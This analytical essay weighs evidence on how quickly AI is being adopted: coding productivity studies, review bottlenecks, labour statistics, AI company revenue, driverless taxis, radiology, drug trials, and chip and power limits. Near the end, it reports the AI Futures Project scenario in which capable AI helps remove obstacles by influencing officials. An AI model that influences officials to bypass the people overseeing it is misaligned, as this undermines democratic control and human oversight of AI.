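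The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. After finishing, they believed AI had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took them 19% longer with AI.

Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence than a survey, but it covered only 16 people, who knew their code unusually well and used tools that are now out of date. The more durable finding is that they misjudged even the direction of the effect. That is good reason to distrust the many estimates of AI's benefits that rely on workers' own reports of time saved.

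METR began repeating the experiment in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more programmers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Suppose AI halves the working time of half of all programmers and does nothing for the rest. If everyone it helps refuses to take part, the experiment will find no effect. *AI coding tools and productivity*, a less authoritative account, adds that METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 to recruit a larger group of 57, which may have made people less willing to give up their tools.

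METR thought AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but warned that its data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026). Bowley (2026) points out in *METR’s developer productivity research* that people who cite the repeat as proof of an 18% boost are claiming something METR did not. The refusals show how attached programmers have become to AI, but not that it makes them faster, since the people in the first trial liked a tool that was slowing them down.

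### A company that doubled its pull requests

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before the team merges it into the main program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within 12 months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026.

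The records covered 802 developers, of whom 564 were active for at least three months. Those 564 had averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025. In April 2026, ten months after the announcement, the active ones averaged 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

Some of that growth might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, adjusting for company-wide changes each month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Starting to use AI accounted for an increase of only about 12%, and the rest came as developers used the tools more.

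The size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods estimated increases of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute growth caused by AI to the passage of time. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the most productive ones may have used it most.

There is little sign that people inflated the number of pull requests by splitting one change into several, as they can when the count becomes a target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The records do not measure how much the extra code was worth.

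Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. Claude Code spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

AI helped much more on newer projects. The pooled estimate was a 44% increase in output for projects created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% for older ones. This may partly explain why the company's results differ from the slowdown METR found, since METR's programmers all worked on mature projects.

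### Review and testing as weak links

Before a team can safely release new code, someone has to check that it does what the team wanted, does not break the rest of the program and does not give attackers a way to misuse it. Automated tests catch some of these problems, but people have to decide what to test and what counts as a correct result.

Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers have time for 12. If AI raises the number written to 30, reviewers can still approve only 12, so the team ships 20% more while its review queue grows by 18 changes every week. The team can hire reviewers, automate some of the checking, or review changes less carefully. The company that He and colleagues studied did some of each.

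| | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The total number of changes tripled, and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. If the 11% applies to early 2025, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

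This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

Human review did become the bottleneck, as a weak-link account predicts, but the company routed much of the work around it in under a year rather than decades. It could do this because no law requires a person to read each change to customer-support software. A maker of aircraft controls or medical devices could not switch so easily.

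The company was also an unusually favourable case because it already used AI enthusiastically and did not limit engineers' spending on the tools. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average. Even there, a typical user took about nine months to double their output.

### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It covered three generations of AI coding tools. The first suggests the next lines as a programmer types. The second, which includes Claude Code, writes and edits code alongside the programmer. The third works alone on an assigned task. The economists matched each adopter of a tool with a similar user from the same week a year earlier.

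They then measured output at each stage between writing code and releasing a finished version.

| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, the usual measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. To explain the gap, Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which each stage requires both the previous stage's output and human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs is 0.25, which makes the inputs strong complements. In the earlier two-task example, an elasticity that low would limit the total gain to about 26%, even if one task became infinitely fast. This figure is close to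 30% partly by coincidence, because the fitted model has more stages.

People may be the bottleneck, but other factors could produce similar numbers. AI tends to write longer code than a person would, so 17 times as many lines doesn't mean 17 times as much useful software. Programmers may also use AI for small experiments that they never intended to release. Releases also vary in size, so a team that publishes a new version every month and uses AI to put twice as many features into each would show no increase in releases.

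The evidence on what people use is harder to dismiss. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four marketplaces. The number rose sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, a little on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of these apps had almost no users.

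The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to discover them. If the second explanation is right, users' limited time and attention are a bottleneck that better programming tools can't remove. But the study leaves out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where much of the benefit might appear.

The earliest generation of tools raised releases by 10%, and all three together raised them by 30%, so better tools still made a difference. That counts against the strongest version of the bottleneck thesis, in which more capable AI does nothing to shorten the delay.

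### AI in the productivity statistics

Labour productivity is a country's output divided by the hours people work. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI's effect was now visible in the American figures. Productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the previous decade's annual average of 1.4%. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, disagreed. He said AI was everywhere except in the macroeconomic data, echoing Solow's remark about computers.

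A rough calculation shows why this question is hard to settle. Workers surveyed by Bick, Blandin and Deming reported saving time equal to 1.4% of all working hours by late 2024. If people had turned every saved hour into extra work, productivity would have risen by about 1.4%, or 0.7 percentage points a year, over the two years after ChatGPT appeared. US productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a recession or a change in which industries are growing.

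The same numbers make it doubtful that AI caused the whole jump in 2025. To add 1.3 points in one year, AI would have needed an effect in those 12 months almost as large as that of all the time savings workers had reported up to then. This is possible, since both the tools and their use improved, but workers may exaggerate the savings, as the programmers in METR's study did.

A stronger test would compare industries to see whether productivity rose most in those that use AI most, and whether it was already rising faster there before they adopted it. National totals cannot show this. They also miss some of the benefit, because a free answer from ChatGPT at home adds nothing to measured output. A small effect so far would fit both *AI 2027* and the bottleneck thesis.

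### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI were replacing people, the first signs might be in hiring, because a firm can more easily leave a junior post empty than dismiss someone. In a study first released in 2025 as "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen look for these signs in the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. They compare young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, with those in less exposed ones.

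In the August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers in less exposed jobs, up from a gap of 13% in the first version. The gap is relative, so it does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. If employment in both groups had started at 100 and grown to 110 in the less exposed jobs, a 19% gap would put the most exposed jobs at about 89.

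Remote work is another possible explanation. Most jobs that AI can help with are done on a computer, so people can also do them from home. A firm whose experienced staff work remotely may find it harder to train beginners, or may hire cheaper workers abroad, and would then recruit fewer graduates even without AI. The researchers tested this in 2025 by leaving out occupations that people can do remotely, and the gap remained. Remote work is therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, though it could still explain part of it.

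The timing is another reason for doubt, because the gap began to open in late 2022, when ChatGPT was new and could not yet do much of a junior programmer's job. Interest rates were also rising quickly, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The researchers compare workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of shocks that affect all of a firm's workers equally, but a firm short of money may cut junior jobs first.

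*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that by the end of 2024 chatbots had made no detectable difference to earnings or recorded hours in any of 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. The paper linked a survey of about 25,000 workers to official records of pay and hours, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Most of the employers encouraged chatbot use, and workers reported saving about 3% of their time.

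Both findings could be correct. The Danish study mostly covers people who already had jobs, while the American gap is in how many young people firms employ. The Danish data also stop before AI agents became common, so we can't use them to draw conclusions about 2026.

Employment is an awkward measure of the bottleneck thesis. Cheaper programming could lead customers to order so much more software that firms hire more programmers, so AI would have changed the industry without reducing jobs. Managers might also stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do next year. But if the Stanford researchers are right about the cause, some young people felt the effects within four years, much sooner than a forecast of decades would suggest.

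### What customers pay

AI companies' sales have grown far faster than any of these measures of output. The best figures are Anthropic's, because it had to publish audited accounts and quarterly results before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier.

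Growth from one quarter to the next slowed from 144% to 47%. Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, but the increase also shrank in dollars, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts account for about $600 million of that drop, less than half.

OpenAI has not published such a filing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an unnamed source who put its revenue for the same three months at $10 billion, nearly three times that of a year earlier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a leaked statement in which OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion.

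News reports in late September put OpenAI's annualized revenue much higher, at close to $70 billion. Annualized revenue is an estimate of what a company would earn in a year if recent sales continued, often one month's sales multiplied by 12. Less than two weeks later, Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reported the lower figure and attributed most of the gap to an attempt to count OpenAI's revenue the way Anthropic counts its own. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, includes sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon. A source gave CNBC a similar explanation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026).

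The quarterly total supports the lower figure of $50 billion. Annualized revenue of $70 billion would mean sales of about $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together. That would be less per month than in the spring, when OpenAI took in $6.7 billion over three months. At $50 billion, September's sales come to about $4.2 billion, which fits steady growth. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has since confirmed in an interview that annualized revenue was close to $50 billion. The $70 billion figure was therefore too high by OpenAI's usual method.

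Even the corrected revenue shows that many customers find AI worth paying for, so it is unlikely that firms are only experimenting. But heavy use is concentrated, with about 11,900 customers that each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over 12 months supplying 74% of its revenue, according to Sacra. That averages roughly $2.2 million each, compared with about $230 for each of its 40 million smaller customers.

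Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending around nine times as much. Much of the boom therefore came from early adopters using AI far more heavily, which can happen while the share of firms using it rises by only a few points.

Revenue measures what users spend on AI, not how much they produce with it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code grew about 20-fold while output less than doubled. The two developers' combined sales of $27 billion a quarter are only about 0.1% of world output. Some of the use also depends on investors' money, because OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue. If OpenAI had to charge enough to cover its costs, some customers would probably use less.

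OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, at least for a while. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, put annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. People familiar with the matter blamed the disappointing debut of its newest model, GPT-6.2. Sales had surged after the better-received GPT-6 came out in September.

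If they are right, customers' spending responds to a model's quality within weeks, which is a closer connection between capability and use than Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But some customers may only have switched between OpenAI and its rivals, in which case a better model changes the companies' market shares more than total AI use.

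## Driving, medicine, laboratories and electricity

Software teams can usually undo a bad change within minutes and copy a good one for almost nothing. Makers of driverless cars, medical devices and drugs can do neither, so the bottleneck thesis should be strongest in their fields. A delay supports the thesis only if a more capable system would not have shortened it.

### Driverless taxis: the promises and the fleet

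Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* recalls that an executive at the Chinese company Baidu promised in 2015 that driverless cars would be on sale by 2020, and that Lyft's president expected in 2016 that they would carry most of its passengers within five years. General Motors said it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels by 2019, and Ford said the same for 2021, according to AEI's *Your autonomous vehicle ride might take a while*. None of these forecasts came true. Some people doubted such forecasts at the time, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. When Elon Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020, Lee offered to eat them all if they appeared, and Brooks agreed to help.

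Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, got furthest. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. These dates come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Waymo's ridership grew quickly after 11 years of development. It rose from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*). The next doubling, to 500,000 in May 2026, took about a year (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, 2026). In October, when Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 15 cities, the weekly total was still only a little over half a million (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026).

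### How safe the cars are

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The company adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive and, in the figure for all injuries, for unreported crashes. But the human benchmark leaves out freeways.

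IIHS independently examined crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on a ramp, so the researchers counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The result varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

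Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that these studies compare new cars carrying expensive sensors with the average car on the road, which may be old. Part of the benefit could come from automatic emergency braking, which a car with a human driver could also have. This is a fair reason not to credit the AI with the whole improvement, but passengers and pedestrians are safer either way.

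Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had roughly three over the same distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

### Which delays a better driver would have removed

Waymo began driving on California's freeways in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled its fleet in June to correct the software and returned in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred it from freeways after three cars entered a closed construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction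 zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

A missing ability caused this delay, though it is formally a legal one. The same is true of a December 2025 recall over cars that passed stopped school buses, and of the service pauses in May after others drove into flooded streets. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles that people handle instinctively. Waymo called the incidents largely isolated.

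These faults are compatible with a good injury record, because odd situations are rare and most end without a crash. They also fit Narayanan's view, in his conversation with Cotra, that AI often needs real use to learn to handle unusual cases. But human drivers can usually follow a police officer's signals at a type of roadblock they have never seen. A system that generalised as well as they do would need less practice on public roads, so even the testing delay depends partly on capability.

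New York state law, by contrast, requires a licensed driver to keep a hand on the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing robotaxis outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February 2026 for lack of support in the legislature, as Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026) reports. Drivers' groups had objected over safety and jobs. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blames opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions for keeping Waymo out of the city while it operated in ten others. A flawless robotaxi would remove the safety objection but increase the threat to jobs.

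Public opinion can also turn against a company as it expands, even if its cars are getting safer. Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, but accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). One company's failure can hurt its rivals too. After a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 and dragged her 20 feet, regulators tightened oversight of the industry, and Cruise's owner, GM, scaled back its plans, according to Fox News' *New York halts robotaxi expansion plan*.

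Cost is harder to classify. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But its cars carried no passenger for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter, and remote staff had to help them about four times per 100 rides. Better software could reduce the need for remote help, but Waymo would still need to clean its cars and build depots.

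| Delay | Main cause | Would a better driving system have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| **2009 to 2020, before public service** | Missing capability and road testing | Mostly |
| **Freeways in 2026** | Construction zones and police stops | Yes |
| **New York** | State law and drivers' jobs | No |
| **Size of the fleet** | Cars, depots, staff and demand | Partly |

Driverless taxis therefore took so long mostly because AI could not yet drive. New York's delay does support the bottleneck thesis, but it applies to only one state, and a vote could end it. Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which would provide about 2.5 million rides a week at the current number of rides per car.

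Cotra distinguishes between the first and the last places to change. A technology becomes universal only when the most cautious adopters take it up, but its first large effects can come much earlier. Phoenix had driverless taxis in 2020, yet all of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 add up to less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a single year.

### Radiology: many approved tools and more radiologists

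In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

Use was much lower than that number suggests. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) found only two uses with more than 10,000 claims each: assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease. Claims miss tools that hospitals pay for from their own budgets, so surveys give a fuller picture. Among members of the European Society of Radiology who responded to surveys, the share using AI in clinical work rose from 20% in 2018 to 48% in 2024. The 48% includes radiologists who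 use only one tool for one kind of scan.

Meanwhile, demand for radiologists grew. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

Some of the reasons are limits on what the tools can do. A typical tool looks for one condition in one type of image, so a hospital would need dozens to cover everything a radiologist reads. Even then, reading is only part of the job, and Mousa cites a study in which it took up only 36% of radiologists' time. Tools can also fail when they are used at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that it often did worse on images from other hospitals. The network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an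 image came from, so it may have been relying on clues to the image's origin instead of signs of disease.

Law and habit can also let medicine adopt a tool quickly when someone pays for it, even if the tool doesn't work well enough. In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer program for marking suspicious areas on mammograms, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, soon began to pay extra for its use. By 2008 radiologists were using such programs on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without the software and found no improvement in accuracy.

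Modern systems do better. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score, and only the highest-risk scans went to two radiologists instead of one. This reduced the number of readings by 44% without missing more cancers at screening. But the researchers also had to count the cancers that appeared between screening visits, because the software might have missed them. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with the AI, compared with 1.76 under ordinary screening. Testing a more accurate program would have taken just as long, because each woman needed two years of follow-up. The trial finished enrolling women in December 2022, and the results came out in January 2026.

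Clinicians seemed to be taking up AI faster in early 2026. OpenEvidence, whose chatbot answers doctors' questions from medical literature, said that American clinicians consulted it about 18 million times in December 2025, six times as often as a year earlier. This is the company's own count, and it covers clinicians looking up evidence rather than letting AI make the diagnosis.

Utah went further in January, when it allowed a system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors still had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The state used a programme that can suspend ordinary rules for experiments, so legal barriers can fall quickly for low-risk tasks once a system seems good enough.

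The delay in radiology was therefore partly due to the limited capability of AI tools, many of which were approved for tasks too narrow to replace much of a radiologist's work. Better tools would still have faced delays, because follow-up takes as long as the disease does and doctors remain liable for mistakes.

### What AI has shortened in drug development

A drug developer chooses a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and then looks for a molecule that acts on it safely. Human trials follow in three phases. In phase 1 researchers mainly test safety, in phase 2 they look for signs that the drug works, and in phase 3 they test it in many more patients.

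| Stage | Typical duration | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| **From target to candidate molecule** | 4.5 years | About 13 months at one company |
| **Remaining laboratory and animal tests** | 1 year | Little clear change |
| **Phase 1** | 2.3 years | Little clear change |
| **Phase 2** | 3.6 years | Little clear change |
| **Phase 3** | 3.3 years | Little clear change |
| **Regulatory review** | 1.3 years | Depends mainly on policy |

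The first two durations come from Paul and colleagues' *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010). The others are averages for 2011 to 2020 from a report by the trade group BIO and its partners. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, reports the 13 months as its average for 22 candidates it selected between 2021 and 2024. Even if every developer matched that average, the total would fall only from 16 years to about 12.6.

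Insilico's best-known drug, rentosertib, is an example of the imbalance. The company took about 18 months to go from a new target to a candidate molecule for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It then took more than four years to publish phase 2 trial results, in June 2025. The trial had only 71 patients and 12 weeks of treatment. Lung capacity improved at the highest dose and fell slightly with a placebo, which is promising but far from proof that the drug works.

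Some clinical trials take a long time because they measure how a disease progresses. In the phase 3 trial of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, researchers spent two years enrolling about 1,800 people and then treated each for 18 months to see whether their decline slowed. Better AI might find suitable patients sooner, but it could not speed up the decline that the trial had to measure.

Better drugs could still shorten the process indirectly, because a trial needs roughly a quarter as many patients if the expected effect is twice as large. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech's covid vaccine went from the first injection of its phase 3 trial to emergency authorisation in under five months, because infections were common, the vaccine prevented about 95% of them, and governments and companies had accepted the cost of running several stages at once.

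Reducing failures in trials would help more than designing drugs faster. The same industry report put a drug's chance of getting from phase 1 to approval at 7.9%. Phase 2 was the biggest obstacle, with only 28.9% of drugs passing it. If AI raised that rate to 40%, the overall chance would rise to 10.9%, and the same number of attempts would produce 38% more approved drugs. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) counted 21 successes among 24 AI-discovered molecules in phase 1 and 4 among 10 in phase 2. The phase 2 result matches that 40%, but ten molecules are too few to show an improvement.

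How long regulators take to review a drug depends on political decisions. In 2025 the FDA began offering reviews of one to two months for selected drugs, instead of the usual 10 to 12. This shortens the review stage without any advance in AI. The time patients take to respond to treatment is the strongest example in medicine of a delay that more capable AI would not remove.

### Can a chatbot teach laboratory work?

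AI might speed up the research that comes before trials by helping people do experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to use the internet either alone or with LLMs while attempting a series of tasks modelled on work with viruses.

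The main outcome was whether participants completed the core series. Of those with LLMs, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant either. For example, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. So few people completed the series that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

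The result fits the argument about tacit knowledge, since a written answer can't steady a novice's hand or show them what a healthy culture looks like. But Hong and colleagues tested only models from mid-2025, and newer ones might be better at spotting mistakes in a photograph or explaining how to recover from them.

A robot laboratory avoids the problem of training novices. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. Over six rounds, GPT-5 cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% from the previous best method. This is OpenAI's own account of one problem, which suited automation because robots could run many small reactions in parallel and measure the results quickly. Still, it suggests that some laboratories are held back by a lack of equipment that AI can control, and firms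 can buy that equipment.

### Chips and memory

Even AI that works only with text needs physical machines, so a company can't sell more answers than its chips can produce. Agents make this limit more pressing, because an hour of one agent's work can take far more computation than answering a few questions.

Memory is often the constraint. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. If these take up 100 billion bytes and the chip reads 8 trillion bytes a second, it can read them only 80 times a second, so one user gets at most 80 tokens a second, however fast the chip calculates. Companies serve many users each time the chip reads the parameters, but every user's conversation also takes up memory.

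AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers close to the processor. According to Micron, one of its three main makers, making it takes about three times as much silicon wafer as making the same amount of ordinary memory. As AI companies bought more, less manufacturing capacity remained for phone and computer memory, and a general memory shortage followed. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers. Higher prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but a new factory takes years to build and equip.

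### Electricity and the grid

Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. The 17% increase equals the output of eight large nuclear reactors running all year. The figures include data centres that store email and stream video, so they do not measure AI alone.

Besides enough electricity over the year, a data centre needs a grid connection that can supply its full load at any moment. A developer may finish the building before the grid company can install the lines and transformers. In Texas, one of the busiest places for new data centres, large users had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts by late 2025, compared with a record peak demand of about 85 gigawatts for the whole grid. Many of these projects will never be built, because developers apply in several places at once, but grid planners still have to work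 out which ones are real. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026.

But money has eased some physical limits quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the power needs of the leading AI computers were doubling every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked its successor, Colossus 2, as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. xAI also ran gas turbines beside its first site instead of waiting for a full grid connection, though residents objected to the pollution.

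Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The computing power they get may grow by less than their spending. If shortages raised the price of everything they bought by 20%, they could buy only about 47% more than in 2025. The total also includes construction that will not be ready until later.

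The supply limits are real, but they depend partly on how capable AI is. Customers pay more for better models, which helps to finance new factories and power plants, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Grid connections respond less to money, because another billion dollars may not speed up a permit or persuade a town to accept a power line, though these delays usually last years rather than decades.

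A shortage of power or memory would also limit the training of new models, so it could slow capability as well as deployment.

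## Does more capable AI remove its own bottlenecks?

Many of the delays in driving and medicine would have been shorter if the AI had been better. Critics of the bottleneck thesis expect the same to be true much more widely. They think sufficiently capable AI will fit into existing workplaces, learn from little experience, and help people remove whatever obstacles remain. If they are right, the pace of adoption so far is a poor guide to its future pace.

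### AI that works like a colleague

The AI Futures Project made this case in its reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that AI is so general, and in some ways so similar to a person, that people can add it to their work about as easily as a lawyer consults a paralegal. On this view, adopting AI does not require rebuilding the workplace, as electrifying factories did.

Both sides draw on medicine. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program from the health software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it could score well in tests by detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow wherever mistakes could do serious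 harm, partly because of hidden faults like this.

The AI Futures Project replies that such programs belong to an older kind of AI. A hospital had to buy the program, connect it to its systems and train its staff, whereas a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The American Medical Association's figure for second opinions on a diagnosis is only 12%, so the result depends heavily on whom a survey asks and what it counts. But the argument doesn't depend on the higher figure, because individuals can start using a chatbot before their institution decides anything.

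The group also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Competition could strengthen this effect. If one architect's office could deliver drawings in a day instead of a month, its rivals would have to catch up or lose clients. Competition has less effect where a law binds all the competitors, since no hospital can gain an advantage from a treatment that none of them may offer.

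The group's scenario depends mainly on AI developers, governments and armed forces, and does not require most firms to adopt AI. Developers face little regulation and know the technology well, so they could automate their own research first. The resulting systems could then help with other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to reduce bureaucracy. The group accepts that factories and robots would be harder.

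### Twenty hours at the wheel

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has to learn many skills through slow contact with the real world, as driverless cars did. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. On this view, AI needs so much practice because it is data-inefficient, which means it learns little from each example. The group sees no reason why future AI should remain less data-efficient than humans, or stop improving once it matches them.

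This reply is strong where the bottleneck is learning, because a system that could pick up an office's unwritten rules in a week would remove much of the tacit-knowledge bottleneck. It is weaker where people need proof that a system is reliable. Society lets a teenager drive after a short test because it has a century's experience of how people drive and whom to blame when they crash. A new machine might have unfamiliar faults, so it would still need long testing however fast it learned.

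Fast learning also does not remove the need for drug trials or tests of economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people. The AI Futures Project notes that people have learned a great deal about society from history and conversation, and that ChatGPT holds a few hundred million conversations a day. An AI that learns efficiently could learn a lot from those conversations about what people want, but not how a new drug affects them after two years.

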